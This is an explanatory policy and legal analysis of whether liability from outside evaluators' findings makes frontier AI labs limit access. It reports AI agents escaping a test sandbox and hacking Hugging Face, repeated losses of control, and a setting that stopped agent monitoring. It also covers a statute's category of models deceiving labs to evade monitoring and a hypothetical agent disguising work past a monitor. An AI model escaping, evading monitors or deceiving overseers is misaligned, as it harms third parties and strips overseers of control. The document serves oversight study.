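# Does legal exposure from outside red-team findings make AI labs less willing to grant access?

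## What do outside evaluators do, and what would a chilling effect look like?

Labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (statutes call them frontier developers), test those models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Many labs also give access to outside evaluators, who are independent people or organisations that test a lab's models or examine its safety practices. What an evaluator finds can create legal exposure for the lab, meaning penalties, lawsuits, government orders and duties to report. A chilling effect occurs when fear of legal consequences reduces some lawful and useful activity, which here would be giving evaluators access. Labs mostly decide for themselves whom to admit and how much to show them, so a lab worried about legal exposure could greatly reduce that access.

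### What evaluators test, and with how much access

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, calls this adversarial testing. Testers write jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), gradually push a model past its limits over a long conversation, look for cases where its safety rules conflict, and rephrase requests it has learned to refuse. Results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and even an expert team can miss an attack that someone else finds after release. Evaluators also rerun a lab's own tests to see whether they get the same results, or check whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge.

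How much an evaluator can learn depends on access, and the lowest level is the public interface, which anyone can use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists its drawbacks. The product's safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics, and any danger comes to light only after release. Most evaluators still had only this level of access at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

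At the next level of access, the lab lets evaluators test a model before release. They still only send prompts and read the responses, which specialists call black-box access, though the lab sometimes also shares the model's written reasoning. The lab can also provide a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, and turn off the filters around it. Without these changes, evaluators may not be able to tell whether a model that refuses a question about pathogens could have answered it.

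Deeper forms of access expose the model's internals. Grey-box access exposes some of them, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes all of them and lets the evaluator train the model further, which can bring out abilities that prompting alone would miss. A careless or dishonest evaluator with white-box access could also leak more.

Charnock and colleagues rightly treat information and time as separate from access to the model, since a lab can give an evaluator plenty of one and little of another. An evaluator may get a model before release without being told how the lab tested it, or may have to finish within days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

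The most extensive kind of outside evaluation is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access to a lab's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, typically while working in its offices (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The evaluator can then study the company as well as the model. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one staff member of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting could stop an agent's activity from being monitored, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Such a finding is more direct evidence of how the company runs itself, and perhaps of whether its public assurances were true, than a list of successful jailbreaks.

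### Who evaluates, and on whose terms

Outside evaluators include private organisations, government institutes and independent researchers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK's and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues note that these institutes' pre-release tests have found problems that labs then fixed. Independent researchers, at universities and elsewhere, often have only an ordinary user account.

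Labs have reasons to grant outside evaluators access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can see this material in confidence and tell the public what conclusions it supports.

Labs usually set the terms of outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that participation is voluntary and comes mostly from a few developers, and that evaluators work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The Frontier Model Forum also describes this discretion, saying that developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce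 meaningful test signals". Some rules now require outside scrutiny, including an Illinois statute under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, but most access still depends on a lab's consent.

### Two legal risks that need different remedies

People discussing legal risk in AI testing often don't distinguish between the risk to the tester and the risk to the company whose model fails the test.

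A university researcher might try to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack so that she can report the weakness. The lab's terms of service forbid such requests, and its systems for catching misuse may not distinguish her from a criminal. She could lose her account, and she may fear a lawsuit if she publishes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reported that some researchers had these fears. It proposed a researcher safe harbor, a commitment by labs to protect good-faith testers from bans and legal reprisal.

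On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It described the software vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as minor and previously known. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive had alerted the Treasury Secretary. Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) also traced the government's action to a phone call from Amazon's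 chief executive. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

A safe harbor for researchers would not have helped Anthropic here, because the order was directed at the lab. Only a limit on what the government may do with such a finding could have made the order less severe. A law that reduced labs' penalties would leave the university researcher as exposed as before. A lab can change its own terms to promise not to sue or ban her, but it cannot guarantee itself leniency from a regulator or a court.

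The Fable 5 case is a limited guide to how labs will treat evaluators. Customers already had the model, and Amazon was Anthropic's investor and cloud host, so turning evaluators away would hardly have prevented the order. Refusing access mainly protects a lab from exposure to findings that no other outsider could make. Charnock and colleagues, writing on embedded assessments, imagine an evaluator who discovers that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by AI agents after the lab had publicly vouched for the system. They argue that while such assessments remain voluntary, a lab that hosts one takes on legal and reputational risks that a lab can avoid by refusing. They warn that this could reduce both the number of labs willing to take part and the depth of access they allow. They infer this from labs' incentives and do not measure the effect.

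### The forms a chilling effect could take

A lab that feared what evaluators might find could refuse, narrow or delay access, take control of publication, keep fewer written records, or choose lenient evaluators.

Refusal is the form of chilling effect that is easiest to picture and count. A log of requests, with dates, answers and the reasons given, would reveal it. Evaluators are best placed to keep such a log, but they need the labs' goodwill and so have a motive not to publish it. For the same reason, they may not ask for access they expect a lab to deny, and the log would not count those cases as refusals. More important, a lab can grant less access than an evaluator requests, so it rarely has to refuse outright. Every assessment could therefore become shallower without a single recorded refusal.

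Narrower scope is visible only when the access a lab granted is compared with what an evaluator requested or the lab promised. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, had promised employee-level access, but the embedded pilot programme that followed in November 2026 appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One pilot, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, runs for six weeks and covers the company's internal alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary access but judged that it fell short of the pledge. A tally of refusals would miss this shortfall because it would count the pilots only as new grants of access. None of this establishes that legal worry set the limits, but outsiders can see some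 of them, partly because evaluators negotiated the right to describe them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the organisation's agreed right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

The timing of access can matter as much as its scope. An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before launch has little chance to study what happened during training or while the lab's own staff were already using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says outsiders often worked this way until recently. It argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A shift towards later access would show up in the dates when training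 ended, internal use began, the evaluator started work and the model was released. Charnock and colleagues suspect a further bias where a lab chooses when each assessment happens, since it may invite evaluators when it expects good results. Someone with a record of the lab's incidents could check whether it invites evaluators less often after bad ones.

A lab can give evaluators more access while tightening its control over what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had brought METR's team into its offices and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Redactions can be legitimate, since some details would help attackers. An exit clause, which lets a lab leave an evaluation before its findings are published, is harder to justify on those grounds. To detect misuse, outsiders would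 need the wording of the contract and a statement from the evaluator on whether the redactions affected its conclusions. They would also need a public notice when each assessment begins, because they may otherwise never learn about an assessment that a lab abandons halfway.

Charnock and colleagues observe that courts may be able to demand board minutes and incident reports once a lab has shared them with evaluators, which may make labs reluctant to share them. They also warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot observe. A lab could also stop writing such things down, which would be the hardest form of chilling effect to detect. The best evidence would probably come from changes in a lab's document-retention rules, from former employees, and from evaluators who hear about an incident in an interview and then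 find no file on it.

Finally, a lab can choose its evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from "shopping for favorable auditors". If a lab never contacts an evaluator again after a harsh report, a count of refusals would miss it. To detect this, researchers would have to track which evaluators a lab invites back and compare what different evaluators found in the same model. Even then, a lab might have a fair reason to drop an evaluator, such as poor security or weak methods.

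Motive is similarly hard to establish for all six. Labs have reasons besides legal risk to limit access, such as keeping their training methods from competitors, protecting their models from theft, and saving engineers' time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", citing the protection of intellectual property. Commercial and legal motives should still produce somewhat different patterns. A lab protecting trade secrets would withhold its training methods but worry little about sharing an old incident report, while a lab that fears liability would worry more about the report. If labs fear liability, access should also tighten around the date a new duty takes effect, and tighten more at the labs it covers than at others. Drafts of the contracts would help distinguish the motives if they showed whether a restriction came from the lab's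 security staff or its lawyers.

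## How can an evaluator's finding become a legal problem for a lab?

If legal worry makes labs restrict access, the restrictions should correspond to particular legal duties and when they began. Most of these duties are very recent. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, the European Commission's power to fine labs dates from August 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Under all of these laws, a lab rarely has to file an urgent report because an evaluator found a flaw. The finding matters more because the lab then knows about the flaw. That knowledge limits what the lab can truthfully tell the public, and it counts against the lab if someone later comes to harm.

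### Reporting duties in the safety laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
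- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
- The lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives the lab to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

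The reportable incident an outside evaluator is most likely to find is deception, which counts even if it hurts nobody. However, the exception for evaluations exempts much of what evaluators produce from reporting. A lab has nothing to report if an evaluator provokes a model into deceiving its monitor, but it may have 15 days to report the same behavior if she finds in the lab's logs that an agent did it during ordinary work.

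Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, some of which apply even without an incident. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. California law does not limit this to assessments by a lab's own staff, so it could cover an embedded evaluator's report on how the lab supervises its agents. A lab might argue that a test of one piece of monitoring software is not an assessment of catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to argue if the lab relies on the software to prevent a catastrophe.

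Large labs must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A lab that breaks its own framework violates the law, even if no harm results. When a large lab releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Giving an evaluator access to a model does not count as releasing it, so access does not by itself require the lab to publish these summaries.

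A finding can reach California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalties, even though the public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through the state's public records law. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may take a finding to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe it shows a violation, and the lab cannot use a contract to stop them. This protection covers employees, so an outside evaluator probably lacks it.

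The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines critical safety incidents in almost the same words, but its reporting deadline is shorter and starts sooner. A lab must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. An evaluator's report could give the lab grounds for that belief, and the lab then could not safely wait to finish its own investigation. New York's reports and summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office must consider forwarding them to the state's Attorney General, so even a routine summary could reach the official who brings penalty cases.

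Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Labs will send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's emergency management agency and report incidents to that agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, with the duty to hire an outside auditor beginning a year later.

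The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Labs can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. In Europe, a lab could therefore have to report a hack by its own model even if nobody was injured.

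Signatories also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, and an evaluator's finding could provide those grounds.

| Law | Deadline for an incident report | Reporting that needs no incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
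|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
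| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates to the model report, within a reasonable time | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

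The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A lab with just over $500 million in revenue would pay at most about 0.2% of it for one violation in California, though several violations would add up. New York set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million before amending the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's maximum grows with the company and is the only one of the four that could cost a very large lab a noticeable share of its income.

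### Enforcement so far

No lab is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the company's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was confident it had complied. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws yet, and the Commission has had the power to fine labs for only four months, so it is unlikely to have completed a case.

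The models behind the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, with their safety filters switched off. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because nobody had died or been injured and the harm was not catastrophic. KQED added that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is debatable, since the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the lab. The state agreed that the hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government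 receives enough information about serious incidents.

A lab can owe the state no incident report and still face a lawsuit over the same event. California opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

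### What a lab knew, and why courts care

Someone suing a lab for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. Reasonable care depends largely on the dangers the lab knew or should have known about. An evaluator's report lets the plaintiff show the date on which the lab learned of a weakness. Without one, the two sides could argue for years about whether anyone could have foreseen it.

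Product liability depends less on what the lab knew. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful, so an evaluator's finding would mainly help to prove that the defect existed. Knowledge matters more in failure-to-warn claims. In California, the plaintiff must show that the manufacturer knew of the risk, or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed it. Courts are still working out how far these rules apply to AI software. The rules are hard to apply when the lab never sold the system that did the damage, as with the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face hack.

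The lab's knowledge probably matters most for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. For a company, the plaintiff must also tie that state of mind to an officer, a director or another senior manager. The state sets no general cap, although the US Constitution forbids grossly excessive awards.

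Test results can be evidence that a company knew about a danger. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but the company sold the car without making inexpensive design fixes. A lab's executives would be in a similar position if they read an evaluator's warning and decided against a cheap fix, and the predicted accident then happened.

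Recent lawsuits against OpenAI use several of these arguments. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, combines claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and wants to hold Altman personally liable. When announcing that suit, the Attorney General accused them of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. An outside evaluator's report would be natural evidence for such an accusation.

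Plaintiffs can also find evidence in other places, such as a chatbot's messages to users, even if a lab turns away every outside evaluator. The *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, which concerns a teenager who died by suicide, quotes ChatGPT's messages to him.

No court is known to have relied on an outside evaluator's report as evidence against a lab. California's suit against OpenAI could lead to the first such use. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents behaved during the Hugging Face incident. Both sides have an obvious reason to study their conclusions. But Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, which would give a lawyer grounds to question those conclusions.

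### False statements to the public and to investors

A lab can also face a claim before anyone is injured if an evaluator's finding contradicts something the lab has told the public. SB 53 prohibits labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large labs from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". New York's law contains the same prohibition and exemption.

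A lab can defend having said that its monitor worked if it had good reason to believe so at the time. It would struggle to defend repeating the claim after reading an evaluator's report that the monitor fails.

California's unfair competition law gives a lab less protection than SB 53 does. The state need only show that a statement was likely to deceive people, whether or not the company knew it was false. Courts can order the company to stop and can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The total can be large if a court counts a violation for every customer the statement misled. SB 53 leaves this older law fully in force, so a good-faith defence under SB 53 may not help a lab sued under the unfair competition law.

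The California Attorney General makes an argument of this kind against OpenAI, alleging that the company assured the public that it tested its experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight". The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In the complaint's introduction, the state relies partly on OpenAI's own admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These remain allegations, but if a court accepts that general assurances about oversight can mislead the public, evaluators' findings about oversight will become much more useful to later plaintiffs.

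Private parties can also sue under the unfair competition law, but only if they lost money or property because of the conduct. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order, and their introduction draws on news reports of AI agents breaking into or misusing other organisations' systems.

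Investors can also sue for fraud under federal securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important when they bought or sold its shares. They must show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. This applies to private companies raising money as well as to listed ones. The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, which is generally liable for an important false statement in its registration documents even if it believed the statement.

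In 2024 a federal judge allowed the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pursue a fraud claim against the software company SolarWinds over a security statement on the company's website. The agency said SolarWinds's internal assessments contradicted the statement. The agency dropped the case in 2025, before a verdict. A lab that praises its safeguards to investors while holding an evaluator's critical report would risk a similar claim.

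### An example: the monitor that misses too much

Suppose a large lab states in its published framework that an automated monitor reviews everything its internal AI agents do, and claims on its website that the monitor catches nearly all harmful actions. An embedded evaluator stages 100 harmful actions, and the monitor flags 35. She also discovers that a tenth of the lab's agents aren't connected to the monitor. Nobody has been harmed. The numbers are invented, but the gap in coverage resembles the flaw METR found at Anthropic.

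The lab has no incident to report in California, because the evaluator staged the harmful actions herself and nobody was injured. It would also have nothing to report in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect, or in the EU, because the flaw has not led to serious harm. That could change if the evaluator searched the lab's old logs and found that an agent had disguised its work to get past the monitor during an ordinary task. If this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the lab would have to report it.

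Several other duties apply immediately. The lab promised in its framework that the monitor would review everything, but some agents were not connected to it, so the lab has probably already violated SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. The low detection rate does not contradict the framework in the same way, because the lab promised only to review the agents' actions. If the lab had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the state would have trouble proving a violation from either finding.

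Both findings probably belong in the lab's next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. If the lab has signed the EU's Code and relied on the monitor to argue that a model's risks were acceptable, it would also have to update its report to the AI Office.

The claim on the website is now a problem too. The lab may have believed it, which would be a defence under SB 53 but not necessarily under the unfair competition law. If an executive repeats the claim next week, the SB 53 defence largely disappears. It is less clear whether leaving an old false statement online counts as making one, so correcting the page is safest. If the lab then raises money and tells investors that the monitor catches nearly everything, the investors would have strong evidence of fraud, but they could recover damages only if they lost money because of the claim.

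Now suppose six months pass and one of the unconnected agents breaks into a hospital's network. If the hospital loses $2 million in income but no patient is injured, California still doesn't require an incident report. The hospital could sue for negligence, though California courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

If the attack delays a patient's treatment and injures her, the lab has lost control of a model and caused bodily injury. It must report this to California within 15 days, and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours if their laws apply by then. The patient can also sue for negligence. She could use the evaluator's report to show that the lab had known about the unconnected agents for six months, and if a senior executive had read it and chosen to do nothing, the patient could ask for punitive damages. If the lab had instead connected those agents within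 a week of the report, and the attack had come from some other weakness, its lawyers might want to show the jury the report as evidence that the company took warnings seriously.

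## When does it pay a lab not to find out?

As in the hospital example, an evaluator's report can hurt a lab or help it, depending on how the lab responds. A lab deciding whether to admit an evaluator doesn't yet know what she will find or how easily it could fix it, so it has to decide on what it expects. A simple rule shows where legal exposure enters that decision. The lab is better off admitting her if

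R + p(V − L) − c > −N

The letters stand for the following:

- R is the reputational gain from accepting outside scrutiny.
- p is the chance that the evaluator finds something serious.
- V is the value to the lab of learning about the flaw and fixing it, including the accidents and lawsuits this prevents.
- L is the legal cost of the finding itself, such as penalties, reporting and its use as evidence.
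- c is the cost of hosting the evaluator.
- N is the penalty for refusing, which could be a fine, lost customers or embarrassment.

OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face hack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so V could be large for a finding that prevents such an incident. Hosting takes vetting, company-managed devices and staff time, though Charnock and colleagues point out that a new employee requires much of this too. N is close to zero for most labs, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised it for Anthropic when he publicly committed to embedded evaluators, because refusing them would now break a promise.

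### The rule with numbers

Suppose R = 5, p = 0.2, V = 50, c = 3 and N = 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If L is 30, admitting the evaluator is worth 5 + 0.2 × (50 − 30) − 3 = 6, and the lab admits her. If L is 80, it is worth 5 + 0.2 × (50 − 80) − 3 = −4, and the lab refuses. The lab starts refusing when L passes 60.

Two changes would restore access at the higher legal cost. If refusing costs the lab 10, it admits the evaluator, because admitting her loses only 4. If the law instead halves L to 40 for flaws that the lab corrects, admitting her is worth 4, so the lab grants access even without a penalty for refusing.

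The two remedies no longer look equivalent once the lab has a third option of admitting the evaluator but showing her less. Suppose narrow access gives her only a 5% chance of finding something serious, but the lab's reputation improves just as much because the public can't tell narrow access from broader access.

| Legal cost of a finding (L) | Penalty for refusing (N) | Full access | Narrow access | Refusal | Lab's best choice |
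|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Full access |
| 80 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | 0 | Narrow access |
| 80 | 10 | −4 | 0.5 | −10 | Narrow access |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | Full access |

With L at 80, the lab chooses narrow access whether or not it faces a penalty for refusing. It loses more than it gains from each serious finding, so it wants the evaluator to find as little as possible. To change that choice, the penalty would have to apply to shallow evaluations as well as outright refusals. If L is halved, the lab gains more than it loses from each finding and prefers full access.

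The rule also suggests that labs confident in their safeguards would invite evaluators, while the labs where an evaluation would be most useful would keep them out or limit their access. With L at 80 and no penalty, a lab would grant full access only if it estimated the chance of a serious finding at below about 7%.

### Reporting a known violation and looking for an unknown one

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how governments can encourage companies to report their own violations without weakening deterrence. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $100 million and the government catches one violator in ten. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay $10 million. If the government charges $10 million to companies that report themselves, reporting costs them no more than keeping quiet would on average. The expected cost of breaking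 the rule stays the same, and the government saves the expense of investigating companies that confess. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to have this effect.

Their model assumes that violators know what they have done. A lab often doesn't know that its monitor has a gap until somebody looks, and looking can make a penalty more likely. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied this problem in pollution law. In one of their examples, the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its Colorado brewery and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the review, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

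An investigation leaves documents and witnesses that make a violation easier to detect. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's examples, the regulator catches 30% of the violators that investigated themselves but only 15% of those that did not. If a violation does $10 million of harm, the fine must be about $33 million for an investigating firm to pay for the full harm on average. A firm that never investigated would expect to pay only $5 million. If a repair costs $6 million, society gains $4 million from it, but the firm saves money by staying ignorant. If the repair costs $12 million, it isn't worth making, and investigating would merely double the firm's expected fine. An outside evaluator probably increases the chance of detection more than an internal review does, because she is a witness the lab doesn't employ and she may publish.

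Pfaff and Sanchirico propose higher fines for firms that did not investigate. In this example, if those firms were fined about $67 million, firms of both kinds would expect to pay $10 million, so investigating would no longer increase a firm's expected fine. Regulators can't easily tell who investigated, but how they discover a violation is a clue. Suppose they find a revealing internal document in 70% of the cases they bring against firms that investigated, and in 20% of the others. They can then set a low fine when they have such a document and a high one when they don't. The article gives these fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but the two kinds of firm have equal expected fines only if the lower fine is one and a third times the harm.

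Under such a rule, a lab would face a smaller penalty if an evaluator's report were found in its files. Current law often does the reverse, because the report helps prove what the lab knew. Companies seem to respond to this incentive in other fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, points to evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

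### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A company may also test less if it has to publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Having to publish both makes testing less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms test. Customers learn more from each test under mandatory disclosure, but there are fewer tests, and either rule can be better for society in their model.

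Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concludes that sellers who may hide bad news have too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. Society loses more when the testing that stops would have found flaws the lab could repair, because that information makes the product more valuable instead of only revealing its value early. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, as labs usually do.

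Polinsky and Shavell's results are a better guide to disclosure duties than to lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell find the same trade-off under negligence law, but only by assuming that courts set the right standard of care and that every firm meets it. Firms in their model therefore never lose a negligence case, so the model leaves out a lab's fear that an evaluator's report will become evidence against it. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the disclosure rule makes no difference in their basic model because customers know the firm will compensate them. This fits AI poorly, since an escaped agent may harm people who never bought anything, and a catastrophe could cost more than the lab can pay.

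### When people read silence as bad news

A lab that hides a bad result may still suffer for it if people notice its silence. Suppose everyone knows that ten labs host evaluators. The lab with the best result publishes it. People then assume that the nine silent labs did worse on average, so the best of those nine gains by publishing too. This continues until only the lab with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and the standard version comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

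Unraveling depends on outsiders knowing that a test took place. If they don't, they can't tell whether a silent lab had a bad result or no result, and as Polinsky and Shavell explain, firms with bad news can hide among firms that know nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators score each lab's flaws from 0 to 100 (worst), that every score is equally likely, and that a lab publishes only if its score is better than the one outsiders assume for a silent lab. If evaluators tested 90% of labs but outsiders don't know which, tested labs with scores above about 76 stay silent. If evaluators tested only half, tested labs with scores above about 59 stay silent, which is roughly two-fifths of those tested.

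A public notice at the start of each assessment would restore this pressure, but it would also make hosting riskier, because a lab could no longer quietly drop an evaluation that went badly. Labs would then have less reason to begin one, which is a problem Polinsky and Shavell identify with mandatory disclosure. Notices would work best if people also knew which labs had turned evaluators away, because then a lab could not avoid suspicion by refusing.

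Companies often face little pressure to disclose information, even when people know it is missing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews research on markets with hidden quality and reports that some sellers still withhold information in many of these markets. For example, makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often do not. Labs can similarly choose which results to include in model cards, the summaries they publish alongside their models.

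Punishing companies for hiding what they know may not make them disclose more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages for concealing an estimate of an asset's value. He found that the seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or getting caught is more likely. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. The liability also applies only to what the seller knew, so a seller can avoid it by never finding out.

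### Volunteers take the risk

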